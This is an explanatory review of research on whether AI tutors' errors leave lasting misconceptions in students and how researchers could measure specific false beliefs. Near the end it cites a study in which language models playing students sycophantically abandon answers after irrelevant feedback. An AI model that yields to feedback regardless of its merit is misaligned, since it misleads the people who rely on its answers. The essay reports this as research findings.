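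The follow-up missed many of the weaker students, who may have been more likely to relapse. The 1,068 students it included were 74% of those who gave valid answers in the second course, and the rest scored 13.5% lower on that test. Students who took the first course but had no matching score in the second had also done about 6% worse at the end of the first. Only 63 students returned after more than a year, compared with 532 who returned after about a month.

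Wilcox and colleagues suggest that many of their students, who scored unusually well, had really changed how they saw motion. They expect students who had only memorized the right responses to forget more. In one earlier study they review, business students remembered material that required deeper understanding better than material they had learned by rote. They also review two follow-ups of teaching on electric circuits, one with a drop of about 25% and one with no drop. If understanding a concept makes it last, a false concept that a student has understood and used might last too, though none of these studies tested that.

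Misconceptions can survive a whole course. Anderson and Libarkin, in *Conceptual Mobility and Entrenchment in Introductory Geoscience Courses*, analyzed more than 3,500 tests from introductory geoscience courses and found almost no improvement on 22 of 73 questions. Nearly half of those 22 were about basic physics and chemistry. In a set of almost 500 matched tests, students were less likely to change their answers on basic physics and chemistry than on geoscience. Settled beliefs therefore explain the poor results in physics and chemistry better than guessing does.

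### When the teacher is wrong

Human teachers, the natural comparison for AI tutors, also make mistakes. *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article by Sadler and Sonnert for the American teachers' union AFT, describes a study of 181 middle-school science teachers and their 9,556 students. Teachers and students answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions. On 12 of these, at least half of the students who were wrong chose the same wrong answer. For example, when asked what happened to the wax of a candle that had burned away, 17% of students correctly answered that it had turned into invisible gases, while 59% thought that all of it had melted and dripped to the bottom.

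Teachers also had to predict their students' most common wrong answer. On the 12 questions with a popular misconception, teachers answered correctly 82.5% of the time but identified the misconception only 42.7% of the time. When teachers answered incorrectly, most chose the wrong answer that was popular with students.

Students gained most on these 12 questions when the teacher knew both the right answer and the misconception. They gained little when the teacher was wrong, or was right but didn't know the misconception. By this measure, a teacher who never addresses a misconception may help students little more than a teacher who holds it. An AI tutor that gives a correct explanation without noticing what the student believes could fail in the same way.

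Sadler and Sonnert suggest that students may end up with their teacher's false belief, but their results don't show this. A later study, *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, comes closer. In it, 2,749 biology students answered 29 questions at the start and end of the school year. Some students gave the right answer at the start but not at the end. This happened about 20% of the time when their teacher knew the answer, and about 30% of the time when the teacher was wrong.

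The researchers attribute this to some teachers confidently teaching the misconception and undoing what students already knew. That fits another of their results. When the teacher was wrong, students did worse on questions where the misconception was more popular, and this decline was steeper than when the teacher was right but couldn't predict the misconception. But a teacher who doesn't understand a topic might also rush it or explain it badly, and students could then adopt a popular wrong answer without hearing it in class. The researchers tested what teachers believed but didn't record what they said.

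Comparing the wrong answers would be a better test of transmission. If teachers pass on their errors, students who switch from the right answer to a wrong one should choose their own teacher's wrong answer more often than other teachers' students do. The test would work best where the teacher's mistake is unusual, since a common misconception has many other sources. Textbooks could offer a cleaner comparison, because every reader of an edition gets the same sentence. Researchers could compare classes that used an edition with the error to similar classes that used an edition without it.

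The teacher studies have no equivalent of a tutor's conversation logs, so they can't establish whether teachers exposed students to a misconception. The extra 10 percentage points in biology also followed a school year with the same teacher, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a single sentence from a chatbot.

### Can everyday misconceptions stand in for a tutor's errors?

The school evidence applies fairly directly to misconceptions that a tutor reinforces. A student whose tutor agrees that heavier objects always fall faster holds the same belief that physics teachers have struggled to correct for decades. That belief is likely to last, though these studies can't show how much the tutor's agreement contributed.

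It is harder to estimate how long seeded misconceptions last. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that intuitive ideas survive partly because daily life keeps supporting them. For example, the sun looks as if it moves across the sky, and people talk about sunrise and warm coats. Nothing in daily life supports a tutor's invented rule about when to use the median, so that error would probably fade sooner than the everyday misconceptions researchers have studied.

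Some seeded errors will have more support than that. If AI tutors tend to make the same mistakes as people, as the teachers in Sadler's study did, many of their errors will match what learners already find intuitive. Support can also come from outside everyday experience, as when other students, websites and even some teachers repeat a false definition of a p-value.

The Colorado students may be a better guide to seeded errors than students with everyday misconceptions are. They learned a view of motion that conflicts with intuition, and months later they retained most of what they had learned. So a taught idea can last without support from everyday experience. But teaching it took a semester of lectures, problems and discussion, so we could expect a tutor's error to last as long only if learners had practiced it a good deal.

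## What long-term studies of AI tutoring have measured

Studies that test learners long after they used an AI tutor are the best place to look for effects on their beliefs that last for months. A few such studies now exist, but nearly all measure test scores, and only one follows particular false beliefs.

The two longest studies rely on records of ordinary AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online math program. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months as some of them began to use AI for homework (summarized in Miller, 2026, *AI's learning penalty is avoidable*).

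The others are randomized trials. The best known, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), involved high-school students. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a math tutor in middle schools, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested an assistant for undergraduates. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem step by step. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) used an AI tutor to argue people out of popular myths about psychology.

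| Study | Learners | Design | When the outcome was measured | Main result | Particular false beliefs or wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismanchian and colleagues | US college students (6,698 test answers) | Word problems compared with graph problems, before and after ChatGPT | On a placement test, after practice of varying length | Odds of a correct answer down 25% | No |
| *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* | 26,811 Chinese secondary students | AI users compared with non-users | Up to about two years after students adopted AI | Exam scores down 20% within six months | No |
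| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school students | Randomized | Within one semester | Scores down 17% with plain GPT-4 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | Randomized by instructor | End of semester | Grades down 0.37 standard deviations | No |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000 middle-school students | Randomized | About a week later | Up about 3 points on one question, for some students | No |
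| OpenAI | Over 300 college students | Randomized | Exam after study sessions | Up about 15% in one subject of two | No |
| Corbett and Tangen | 375 adults | Randomized | Same day, 10 days and 2 months | Belief in a myth 20 points below the control group at 2 months | Yes |

### Better homework, worse exams

After the Chinese students adopted AI, their homework scores rose 18% and their homework time fell 30%. *Economics of Everyday Life #3* (Sheremeta, 2026) reports that the average time fell from 64 minutes to 45. Scores on closed-book exams fell 20% within six months. The declines reached 18% on school entrance exams and 24% on university entrance exams, and the full effect took about two years to appear.

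All that time, a parent who looked only at the homework would have thought the student was improving, and the student may have thought so too. Zhang (2026) reports in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* that the researchers suspect a deceptive sense of fluency, because AI makes the work feel effortless.

The harm seems to be missing knowledge rather than false beliefs. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. If the AI's errors had caused most of the harm, these students should have scored lower too, unless the extra time helped them catch the errors. The researchers, quoted by Miller, add that these students' prior achievement was not unusual. But students chose whether to use AI and how long to work, and those who still put in the time may have been more conscientious in ways that earlier grades don't show.

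Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to plain GPT-4, a tutor with safeguards against giving away answers, or no AI. Plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores. The safeguards largely prevented this drop, but students who used the tutor with safeguards did no better on the exam than those without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some students using this tutor may have lost interest once they realized it wouldn't give them the answers.

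### Ten years of word problems

Rismanchian and colleagues could not randomize who used AI, so they compared two kinds of math problem on ALEKS. A word problem is only text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand to a chatbot. If students were using AI to skip the work, the time they spent on the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anything that affected both kinds equally, such as a weaker intake of students, would cancel out in the comparison.

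In 3.2 million learning records from 2015 to 2025, the time college students spent on word problems fell 26.9% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The relative fall was 31.3% in high school and 9% in middle school. There was no detectable change in Grade 5, where children have less freedom to use a chatbot.

To check whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, the researchers analyzed 12.2 million response times from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide where a student starts in math. Time on word problems fell 11.6% relative to graph problems when the test was unsupervised, but didn't change when it was supervised. If students had become quicker, their times should have fallen in both settings.

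The evidence about learning comes from a much smaller dataset. Students usually take the placement test, practice on the platform, and then retake the test. The test adapts to each student, so strong and weak students get different questions. But the program picks about one question in every 30 at random, and the researchers used only those. Supervised students gave 6,698 answers to 66 such questions. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by an estimated 25% relative to graph problems (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.98).

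Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose 60% of students used to answer a word problem correctly, which makes the odds 1.5. A 25% fall brings the odds down to about 1.13, so about 53% now get it right. At the two ends of the interval, the loss would be 14 percentage points or half a point.

On unsupervised tests, the same calculation gave an 85% *increase* in the odds. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI use best explains both results, because students who let a chatbot do their practice know less when tested without it, while students who use one during the test appear to know more.

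The increase is good evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the supervised decline, because the two changes could have different causes. If students' reading had got worse, for example, they would do worse on supervised word problems, and using chatbots would hide the decline on unsupervised ones. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the program randomized only the questions and not the use of AI.

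The data also don't show whether any given student used a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they can't follow one student from copied practice to a failed question, because the learning records and the placement tests cover different populations. Although the learning records cover ten years, the retention data start only in mid-2020, which leaves a little over two years of data from before ChatGPT to check whether results on the two kinds of question followed the same trend.

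The retention result also has borderline statistical significance. The researchers shuffled the "word" and "graph" labels among the questions 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce an effect this large. It did so 5.6% of the time when they shuffled freely and 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

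Even if AI did cause the decline, these data can't show whether students came to believe anything false. ALEKS logs each answer as correct, incorrect or "I don't know", without the detail needed to identify a misconception. The published analysis groups the answers only as correct or incorrect. An easy next step would be to count the "I don't know" answers separately. If they account for most of the drop in correct answers, the students probably never learned the material. A rise in incorrect answers could reflect misconceptions, but also guesses or slips.

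### An assistant that few students opened

In fall 2025, the University of Maryland gave some classes a study assistant that ran on GPT-4o and drew on the course's own materials. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access. A drop of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

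Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant did this. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), he points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. Few instructors switched it from answering questions directly to guiding students towards the answer, and only two had it in that mode at the end of the semester.

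Arithmetic supports this objection. If the assistant harmed only the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average to lower the whole group's average by 0.37. A drop that large would put an average student near the very bottom of the class, often after a single session.

Liu and colleagues respond that readers should consider the wider use of AI at the university and in society. For example, an official assistant might have made students feel freer to use other chatbots. Chance differences between instructors may also have played a part, since with only about 15 on each side, a few strict graders could noticeably affect the results.

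Whatever caused the lower grades, the trial provides very little evidence about tutor errors, because about 85% of the students with access never saw a message from the tutor. Among those who did use it, 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work, the most obvious situation in which a tutor could approve a mistake.

### Tutors that made students work

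The middle-school trial had better uptake because students used the tutor in class. In March 2026, students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent a class period on a math program called NUMI. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomized three things: which of two sets of topics each student practiced, whether the exercises came with an AI tutor, and whether the student had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. About a week later, everyone took a short test on both sets of topics, so each student's results on the unpracticed topics could be used as a comparison.

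Students with the tutor completed about one question fewer in the first exercise and spent longer on each question. But after a mistake, their next attempt was more likely to be correct, and they needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer. A week later, the benefit was clearest among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly. In that group, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise, a marginally significant difference. They did no better on the equivalent question from the topics they hadn't practiced.

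Three points is a small gain, but about as much as students got from practicing the topic at all. The results on recovery from mistakes are more relevant to misconceptions, because they suggest the tutor helped students fix errors while they worked. It's hard to say whether those errors stayed fixed, because the delayed test had one question for each type of exercise, and a single wrong answer could come from an old misconception or a slip.

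Other positive results have similar limits. In OpenAI's trial, students prepared for two exams with either study mode or ordinary tools such as Google Search and YouTube. The study mode group scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had affected how long some students studied. OpenAI was testing its own product and published these figures before it had finished the analysis. It acknowledges that the trial doesn't show whether the gains last.

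AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a system that chose problems to suit each student's level. Students who used it scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten final exam taken without devices, apparently because they worked harder. Barshay reports that students in Arizona who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end math test than similar students who used it less. But these students weren't randomly assigned, so those who used Goblins more may have been more motivated to begin with.

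### Two months after an argument about a myth

Corbett and Tangen measured beliefs directly. They recruited 375 adults online (average age 40) and asked them to rate 16 statements about psychology from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One statement was that people use only 10% of their brain's potential. Everyone in the trial rated at least one of these myths above 50 and explained in their own words why they believed the one they held most strongly.

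The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. One group discussed their strongest myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to refute it and was told how strongly the person believed it and why. The model replied three times, with evidence aimed at those reasons. Another group read a textbook-style passage of similar length about their myth. The control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. All three groups rated the 16 statements again immediately, after ten days and after two months.

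The table shows the average belief in each person's strongest myth, among those who completed every survey.

| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| AI conversation about something else | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Two months after one short conversation with the tutor, belief in the myth was still 34 points below its starting level. Belief also fell by 14 points in the control group, which received no correction, so without that comparison the whole 34-point drop would have looked like the tutor's effect. The control group's ratings most likely fell because the researchers chose each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to come down when people answer again. Taking the survey may also have prompted some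 people to look things up.

After adjustment for starting beliefs, the AI group was 29 points below the control group at ten days and 20 points below it at two months. For the textbook group, the differences were 17 and 12 points. All four differences were statistically significant. By two months, 20% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 11% of the AI group and 8% of the textbook group, though those who left had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed.

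Corbett and Tangen conclude that the AI conversation beat the textbook at first and that the two then converged, because the difference was no longer significant at two months. Their results only weakly support convergence. The AI group's adjusted advantage was about 10 points straight after the session, 12 points at ten days and 8 points at two months. The confidence interval for the last estimate runs from a 17-point advantage for the AI to a 1-point advantage for the textbook, so the AI's advantage may have partly faded or not faded at all.

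Less of the correction wore off than one might expect from the memory research. On Swire-Thompson and colleagues' index, the AI group's average improvement shrank by about 12% over two months, and the textbook group's shrank by 14%. In the Swire-Thompson study, corrections of comparable myths lost about half their effect in one month. The comparison is rough because the general decline in high ratings probably hid some relapse in the tutoring study. Reading or discussing a full explanation of one myth may also have a more lasting effect than reading short corrections of many.

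The effect didn't spread to other myths. Average belief in the statements people hadn't discussed changed little, with no significant difference between the groups. In earlier research on conspiracy theories, by contrast, a conversation about one theory also reduced belief in others. Corbett and Tangen suggest that psychology myths are isolated errors, while conspiracy theories support each other. School misconceptions could be like either, so testing one tells us little about whether a tutor has fixed the rest.

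These results are good news for AI tutors, which could remove many misconceptions as well as cause some. They also show that one conversation can still affect a belief two months later. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot could raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts on the day of the conversation, but a true belief learned from a tutor has a better chance of lasting than a false one, because the learner will often find it confirmed elsewhere and may find the false one corrected.

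Ratings also don't measure how people use a belief. A teacher might reject the idea of learning styles in a survey and still plan lessons around it, much as students in the warehouse experiments recalled the correction but kept reasoning from the error.

### How much the scores could miss

Good evidence on how AI affects learning is scarce, even apart from the question of false beliefs. A 2026 Stanford review, summarized by Oreopoulos and colleagues, found that studies of AI in schools are growing in number but that far fewer rigorously test cause and effect. Students often performed better while they had access to AI, but the evidence on independent learning and longer-run outcomes was limited and mixed. Tools that guided students' reasoning and discouraged copying looked more promising than general-purpose chatbots.

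Larger trials of the same kind wouldn't necessarily reveal a tutor's errors. In the invented statistics course, the tutor's error raised the share of students with the misconception by only half a percentage point. The middle-school trial, with over 6,000 students, could barely distinguish a three-point difference on one question from chance. It would not have detected a half-point difference, even if the delayed test had included a question about the misconception.

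The same error is much easier to see among the students who heard it, because they were ten percentage points more likely than the others to hold the false belief. Finding that gap requires a record of what the tutor told each student. None of the trials that measured scores was designed to match a tutor's false statements to later answers, so their results are compatible with tutors having caused many misconceptions or almost none. The results can rule out only errors common or damaging enough to lower the average score.

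Corbett and Tangen came closest to the necessary design because they knew what each person believed beforehand, which belief the tutor addressed, and what the person believed two months later. No long-term study in the table has collected this information about a belief that the tutor got wrong.

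## How to test for a specific false belief

To find out whether students still believe a tutor's false statement, researchers need a test that separates students who believe it from those who guessed, slipped or never learned the topic. Researchers can use belief ratings like Corbett and Tangen's for a claim such as "people use only 10% of their brain", but these ratings are less suited to mistaken rules, because students often can't state the rule they are following.

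Methods of testing for a false belief range from a single multiple-choice question to a long interview. *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students' Misconceptions* (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015) covers 273 papers on science misconceptions. Of these, 53% used interviews, 34% used open-ended tests and 32% used ordinary multiple-choice tests. More than half used more than one method, which makes sense because the methods that reveal the most about a student are also the slowest.

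### Wrong options that match a misconception

The cheapest method is a multiple-choice question in which one distractor matches the false belief. For the p-value error, it could look like this:

A trial finds that patients on a drug recover faster than patients on a placebo, with a p-value of 0.03. What does the 0.03 mean?

- A. There is a 3% chance that the drug does nothing.
- B. If the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur 3% of the time.
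- C. Patients on the drug recovered 3% faster.
- D. The difference between the groups is small.

B is correct, and A is the false definition. Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2009) asked 144 Spanish students a similar question near the end of introductory statistics courses, in *How confident are students in their misconceptions about hypothesis tests?* Of these students, 52% chose the correct definition and 12% chose the equivalent of A. Nine students chose the correct definition and at least one wrong one, although the instructions asked for a single answer.

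Another 16% took the p-value to be the chance that rejecting the null hypothesis would be a mistake, so they would read 0.03 as a 3% chance of being wrong to conclude that the drug works. This belief is close to A, since that conclusion is wrong exactly when the drug does nothing. If a question offered both options, students with much the same confusion would split between them, and a researcher who counted only A would underestimate how common the confusion is.

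The numbers in a question also matter, because a false rule can give the correct answer for some numbers. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *The Correct Answer Trap*, describe a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because both numbers are negative. This gives the correct answer, −3. On (−5) − (−8), the same rule gives −3 again, but the correct answer is 3. In their data from the Eedi math platform, two of the 15 questions produced 71% of the cases where a misconception led to a correct answer. Before using a question, it helps to work through it with the false rule to check that the rule gives a wrong answer.

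### Concept inventories

One question can't show that a student applies a belief consistently. A concept inventory has many questions about the ideas in a subject, with wrong answer choices drawn from research on common errors. The original one in science and engineering, the Force Concept Inventory, has 30 questions about simple physical situations. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* (Segado, Adair and colleagues, 2025) reports that college teachers expected high scores on it, but their students averaged just over 40% before the course and 55% after it.

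An inventory can test for the same error in several settings. Some students think that the latest force on an object sets its direction, however it was moving before. They tend to say that a sliding puck goes straight in the direction of a kick, and that a drifting rocket goes straight in the direction its engine pushes it. A student who makes both mistakes probably holds the belief. Varying the setting also helps if diSessa is right that different situations bring different ideas to mind.

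For the p-value error, a second question could use the bag of coins from the beginning. A coin from the bag lands heads five times in a row, which gives a p-value of 0.03 against the hypothesis that it is fair. How likely is it to be fair? Students with the false belief will say 3%, but the answer depends on what else is in the bag. Students have to use the belief to answer, so the question should catch some who can recite the correct definition.

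Existing inventories save a lot of work, but their distractors cover errors that students commonly make. If a tutor invents a rule, the inventory probably has no option for it, and someone will have to write one.

### Asking for a reason and a confidence rating

Choosing A once could still be a guess. Researchers try to rule this out by adding further parts, or tiers, to the question. A two-tier test also asks for the reason. A three-tier test adds one confidence rating for the answer and reason together, and a four-tier test asks for a separate rating for each. For the drug question, the reasons could be:

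1. The calculation uses the data to find how likely it is that the drug does nothing.
2. The calculation assumes that the drug does nothing and finds how unusual the data would be.
3. Smaller p-values mean smaller differences.

The table applies the rules that Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues give for four-tier tests to six possible students.

| Answer | Sure of answer? | Reason | Sure of reason? | Likely explanation |
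|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | Yes | Misconception |
| A | Yes | 2 | Yes | Slip, such as misreading an option |
| A | No | 1 | No | Guess or gap in knowledge |
| A | Yes | 1 | No | Gap in knowledge |
| B | Yes | 1 | Yes | Right answer for the wrong reason |
| B | Yes | 2 | Yes | Correct understanding |

On an ordinary test, the first four students look identical. Asking for a reason distinguishes the student who slipped, and asking for a single confidence rating distinguishes the one who guessed. The fourth student is sure of the answer but not of the reason, so on a three-tier test they could reasonably tick either "sure" or "not sure". Rating confidence in the answer and the reason separately removes this ambiguity.

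A student who guesses blindly has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing A, but only a 1 in 12 chance of choosing both A and reason 1. In practice the second figure will be higher, because students can pick a reason that fits the answer they just gave. The printed reasons can also give students ideas they didn't have. Some tests include a blank line where students can write a different reason, which reduces this problem a little.

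A more serious weakness of the confidence rule is that it counts an error as a misconception only if the student is sure. Castro Sotos and colleagues found that students with misconceptions tended to be less confident than students who answered correctly. A student who hesitantly applies a false rule to every problem will still get them all wrong. I therefore think it is better to report both how many students gave the wrong answer with the matching reason and how many of those were sure.

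### Combining answers with a statistical model

With a longer test, researchers can estimate each student's misconceptions from the whole pattern of answers. Kuo, Chen and de la Torre (2018), in *A Cognitive Diagnosis Model for Identifying Coexisting Skills and Misconceptions*, proposed a model for this called SISM. Experts first list the skills that each question needs and the misconceptions that could affect it. The model then assigns four probabilities of a correct answer to each question, one for each kind of student:

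| | No relevant misconception | At least one relevant misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Has all the skills needed | h | γ |
| Lacks at least one skill | g | ε |

The formula is:

P(correct) = h^(η(1−ω)) × γ^(ηω) × g^((1−η)(1−ω)) × ε^((1−η)ω)

Here η is 1 if the student has all the skills and 0 otherwise, and ω is 1 if the student has a relevant misconception and 0 otherwise. The exponents select the table cell that matches the student. For a student with the skills and a misconception, η and ω are both 1, so the exponent of γ is 1 and the others are 0. Anything to the power of 0 is 1, which leaves P(correct) = γ.

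Nobody knows in advance which students have which misconceptions, so a computer program estimates each student's likely skills and misconceptions from the current probabilities. It then updates the probabilities to fit those estimates and repeats both steps until the probabilities barely change.

SISM uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, which discards useful evidence. Suppose some students lack a skill, and 30% of them also have a misconception. Those with the misconception get a question wrong 95% of the time, and those without it 75% of the time. After three wrong answers, the chance that a student has the misconception rises from 30% to only about 47%, because ignorance explains the errors almost as well. Now suppose that students with the misconception choose its matching distractor 85% of the time, and the others choose it 25% of the time. After a student chooses it three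 times, the chance is about 94%. (Both calculations assume that a student's answers are otherwise independent.)

Other models do use the options students choose. Ma, Sorrel and colleagues, in *A Dual-Purpose Model for Binary Data*, point out that these models tend to be slow to run, and that writing questions with a misconception behind each option takes time and is easy to get wrong. Their own model uses only whether each answer is right, and estimates overall ability alongside misconceptions. They tested it on simulated students who answered 30 questions covering four misconceptions, with nine questions for each. The model correctly identified a student's full set of misconceptions about 83% of the time with 500 students and 86% with 2,000. Real students would probably be harder to classify, because Ma and colleagues generated the simulated answers with the same model they then fitted to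 them.

### Interviews and written explanations

An interviewer can ask questions that no test writer thought of. If a student says that a p-value of 0.03 means a 3% chance that the drug does nothing, the interviewer can ask whether that would also be true if the drug were a sugar pill. Some students will notice the problem, and others will defend the 3%. Kaltakci Gurel and colleagues describe interviews as one of the best ways to uncover misconceptions, but interviews take a lot of time and training, and an interviewer's own expectations can affect the results.

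As a compromise, students can write a sentence or two explaining their reasoning, but having people read the explanations is impractical for 20,000 students. Several research groups have tried using language models to read them instead.

Imran and Bulathwela tested the hardest case, in which a student gives the correct answer for the wrong reason. They had 20,964 responses from Eedi, each with a short written explanation, and used 3,702 of them as a test set. In that set, 61 students reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and 2,221 reasoned correctly. The counts in the last column are approximate.

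| Model | Hidden misconceptions found | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small model trained on Eedi responses | 57% (35 students) | 0.7% (16 students) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% (43 students) | 8.9% (198 students) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% (51 students) | 18.0% (400 students) |

Gemma found the most misconceptions, but raised about eight false alarms for each one. Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a simple yes-or-no classifier won't be usable on its own at any foreseeable accuracy. Their results for BERT suggest that this conclusion is too strong. BERT missed 43% of the misconceptions, but about two-thirds of its flags were correct. But all the data came from 15 questions, so BERT may have learned the typical wrong explanations for those questions and could do much worse on new ones. This matters less for a question that stays in use for years.

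Giving Gemma a description of the expected reasoning cut its false alarm rate from 25.4% to 18.0% without affecting how many misconceptions it found. Many of the remaining difficulties come from the students' explanations, which averaged 16 words and were sometimes too vague for human readers to judge. Imran and Bulathwela suggest asking the student a follow-up question in these cases. They generated such questions for seven students but haven't yet collected answers.

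A conversation provides more evidence of a misconception than one sentence does. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 922 typed conversations between students and human tutors, who had labeled each student's misconception. In the paper's system, a language model writes a description of the misconception, a second program finds the most similar labels in a list of 546, and a language model ranks those. The researchers tested the system on misconceptions that hadn't appeared in its training data. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with extra training, performed best overall, ahead of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

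When the system failed, it typically chose a label with similar vocabulary but different mathematics. For example, one student thought that the gradient of a line was the point where it crosses the y-axis, but the system labelled this as confusing the gradient with the horizontal change. A teacher who relied on that label would try to correct a mistake the student hadn't made.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which label is right. One student said that 7² is 14. The tutor recorded that the student confused squaring with doubling, while the system described the error as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both rules give the same answer for every square. Asking for 5³ would help, because multiplying by the exponent gives 15 and doubling gives 10.

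Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which the tutor thought the student probably or definitely had the misconception. Their results therefore show how well the system names a misconception when there is one, but not how often it would find one in a student who has none. The false alarms in Imran and Bulathwela's study suggest such errors could be a big problem.

### What measurement error does to the results

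Any of these methods will misclassify some students. *Sensitivity* is the share of students with the misconception whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of students without it whom the test clears. Suppose the drug question has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and we use it in the invented statistics course. In that course, 40% of the students who heard the tutor's error hold the false belief, compared with 30% of the others.

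Of every 100 students who didn't hear the error, 30 hold the belief. The test flags 24 of them and 7 of the other 70, for a total of 31. Of every 100 students who heard the error, 40 hold the belief. The test flags 32 of them and 6 of the other 60, for a total of 38. The measured difference is therefore 7 percentage points when the true difference is 10, and a researcher would conclude that the tutor had misled 70 of the 1,000 exposed students when it had misled 100.

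If we know the sensitivity and specificity, we can recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the unexposed students, this is (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.21 ÷ 0.70, or 30%. For the exposed students, it is 0.28 ÷ 0.70, or 40%.

The formula corrects the rate for a group, but doesn't show which flagged students really hold the belief. Among unexposed students, 7 of every 31 flags are wrong. If only 2% of students held the belief, the test would flag about 11 in 100, and fewer than 2 of those flags would be correct. Gemma raised so many false alarms because hidden misconceptions made up only 1.6% of the responses.

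Counting a student as holding the false belief only if they fail both the drug question and the coin question would reduce false positives. If mistakes on the two questions were independent, specificity would rise from 90% to 99%, though sensitivity would fall from 80% to 64%. The real gain in specificity would be smaller, because a student who misunderstands the wording of one question may well misunderstand the other.

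The correction can also mislead if the test works differently in the two groups. Suppose the tutor caused no misconceptions, so 30% of each group hold the belief, but it worded the correct definition in a way that makes option A look right. If specificity falls to 85% among its students, the test flags 34.5% of them. Correcting with the usual 90% gives a rate of 35%, and the tutor appears to have misled 5% of its students. To avoid this, researchers should estimate sensitivity and specificity separately in each group by interviewing some of the students the test flagged and some it cleared.

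Language models playing students are poor substitutes for real students when trying out questions, though they would be cheaper. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a wrong answer to defend and then offered feedback. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91% of the time when the feedback addressed the misconception, and 89% of the time when it addressed a different one. A real student with a stable false belief would be less likely to drop it after irrelevant advice. Extra training made the simulated students more realistic, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found that models needed worked solutions showing where the error occurred to learn a misconception, because final answers alone weren't enough. Schools rarely collect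 such solutions.

### When the test changes the belief

Testing students for a false belief can teach it to them. In *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, Roediger and Marsh (2005) gave students a multiple-choice test followed by a test without options. Taking the first test helped them overall, but they gave some of its wrong options as answers on the second, despite instructions not to guess. The more wrong options they had read, the more often this happened.

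In a study of delayed harms, a question asked in October could teach the p-value error to students whose tutor had taught the correct definition. More of those students would then hold the false belief in March, and the tutor that made the error would look better by comparison.

Telling students the right answer after the test should reduce this risk, but it also corrects the belief that the researcher wants to follow. Many online courses do this automatically. *What Don't You Understand?* (Parker and Zavala-Cerna, 2026) studied medical courses in which students saw a detailed explanation with each question and could try again. This is good teaching, but a later answer no longer shows what the student would have believed without the explanation. Parker and Zavala-Cerna analyzed only first attempts.

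A few changes to the design can help:

- *Use parallel questions.* Give some students the drug question in October and the coin question in March, and give others the reverse. Nobody sees the same options twice, and any difference in difficulty balances out.
- *Test each student on only some beliefs.* If there are 20 questions and each of 20,000 students gets a random five, about 5,000 students answer each question, while three-quarters of the students never see its distractors.
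- *Ask for an explanation first.* Students who write down their reasoning before they see the options can't have got it from them.
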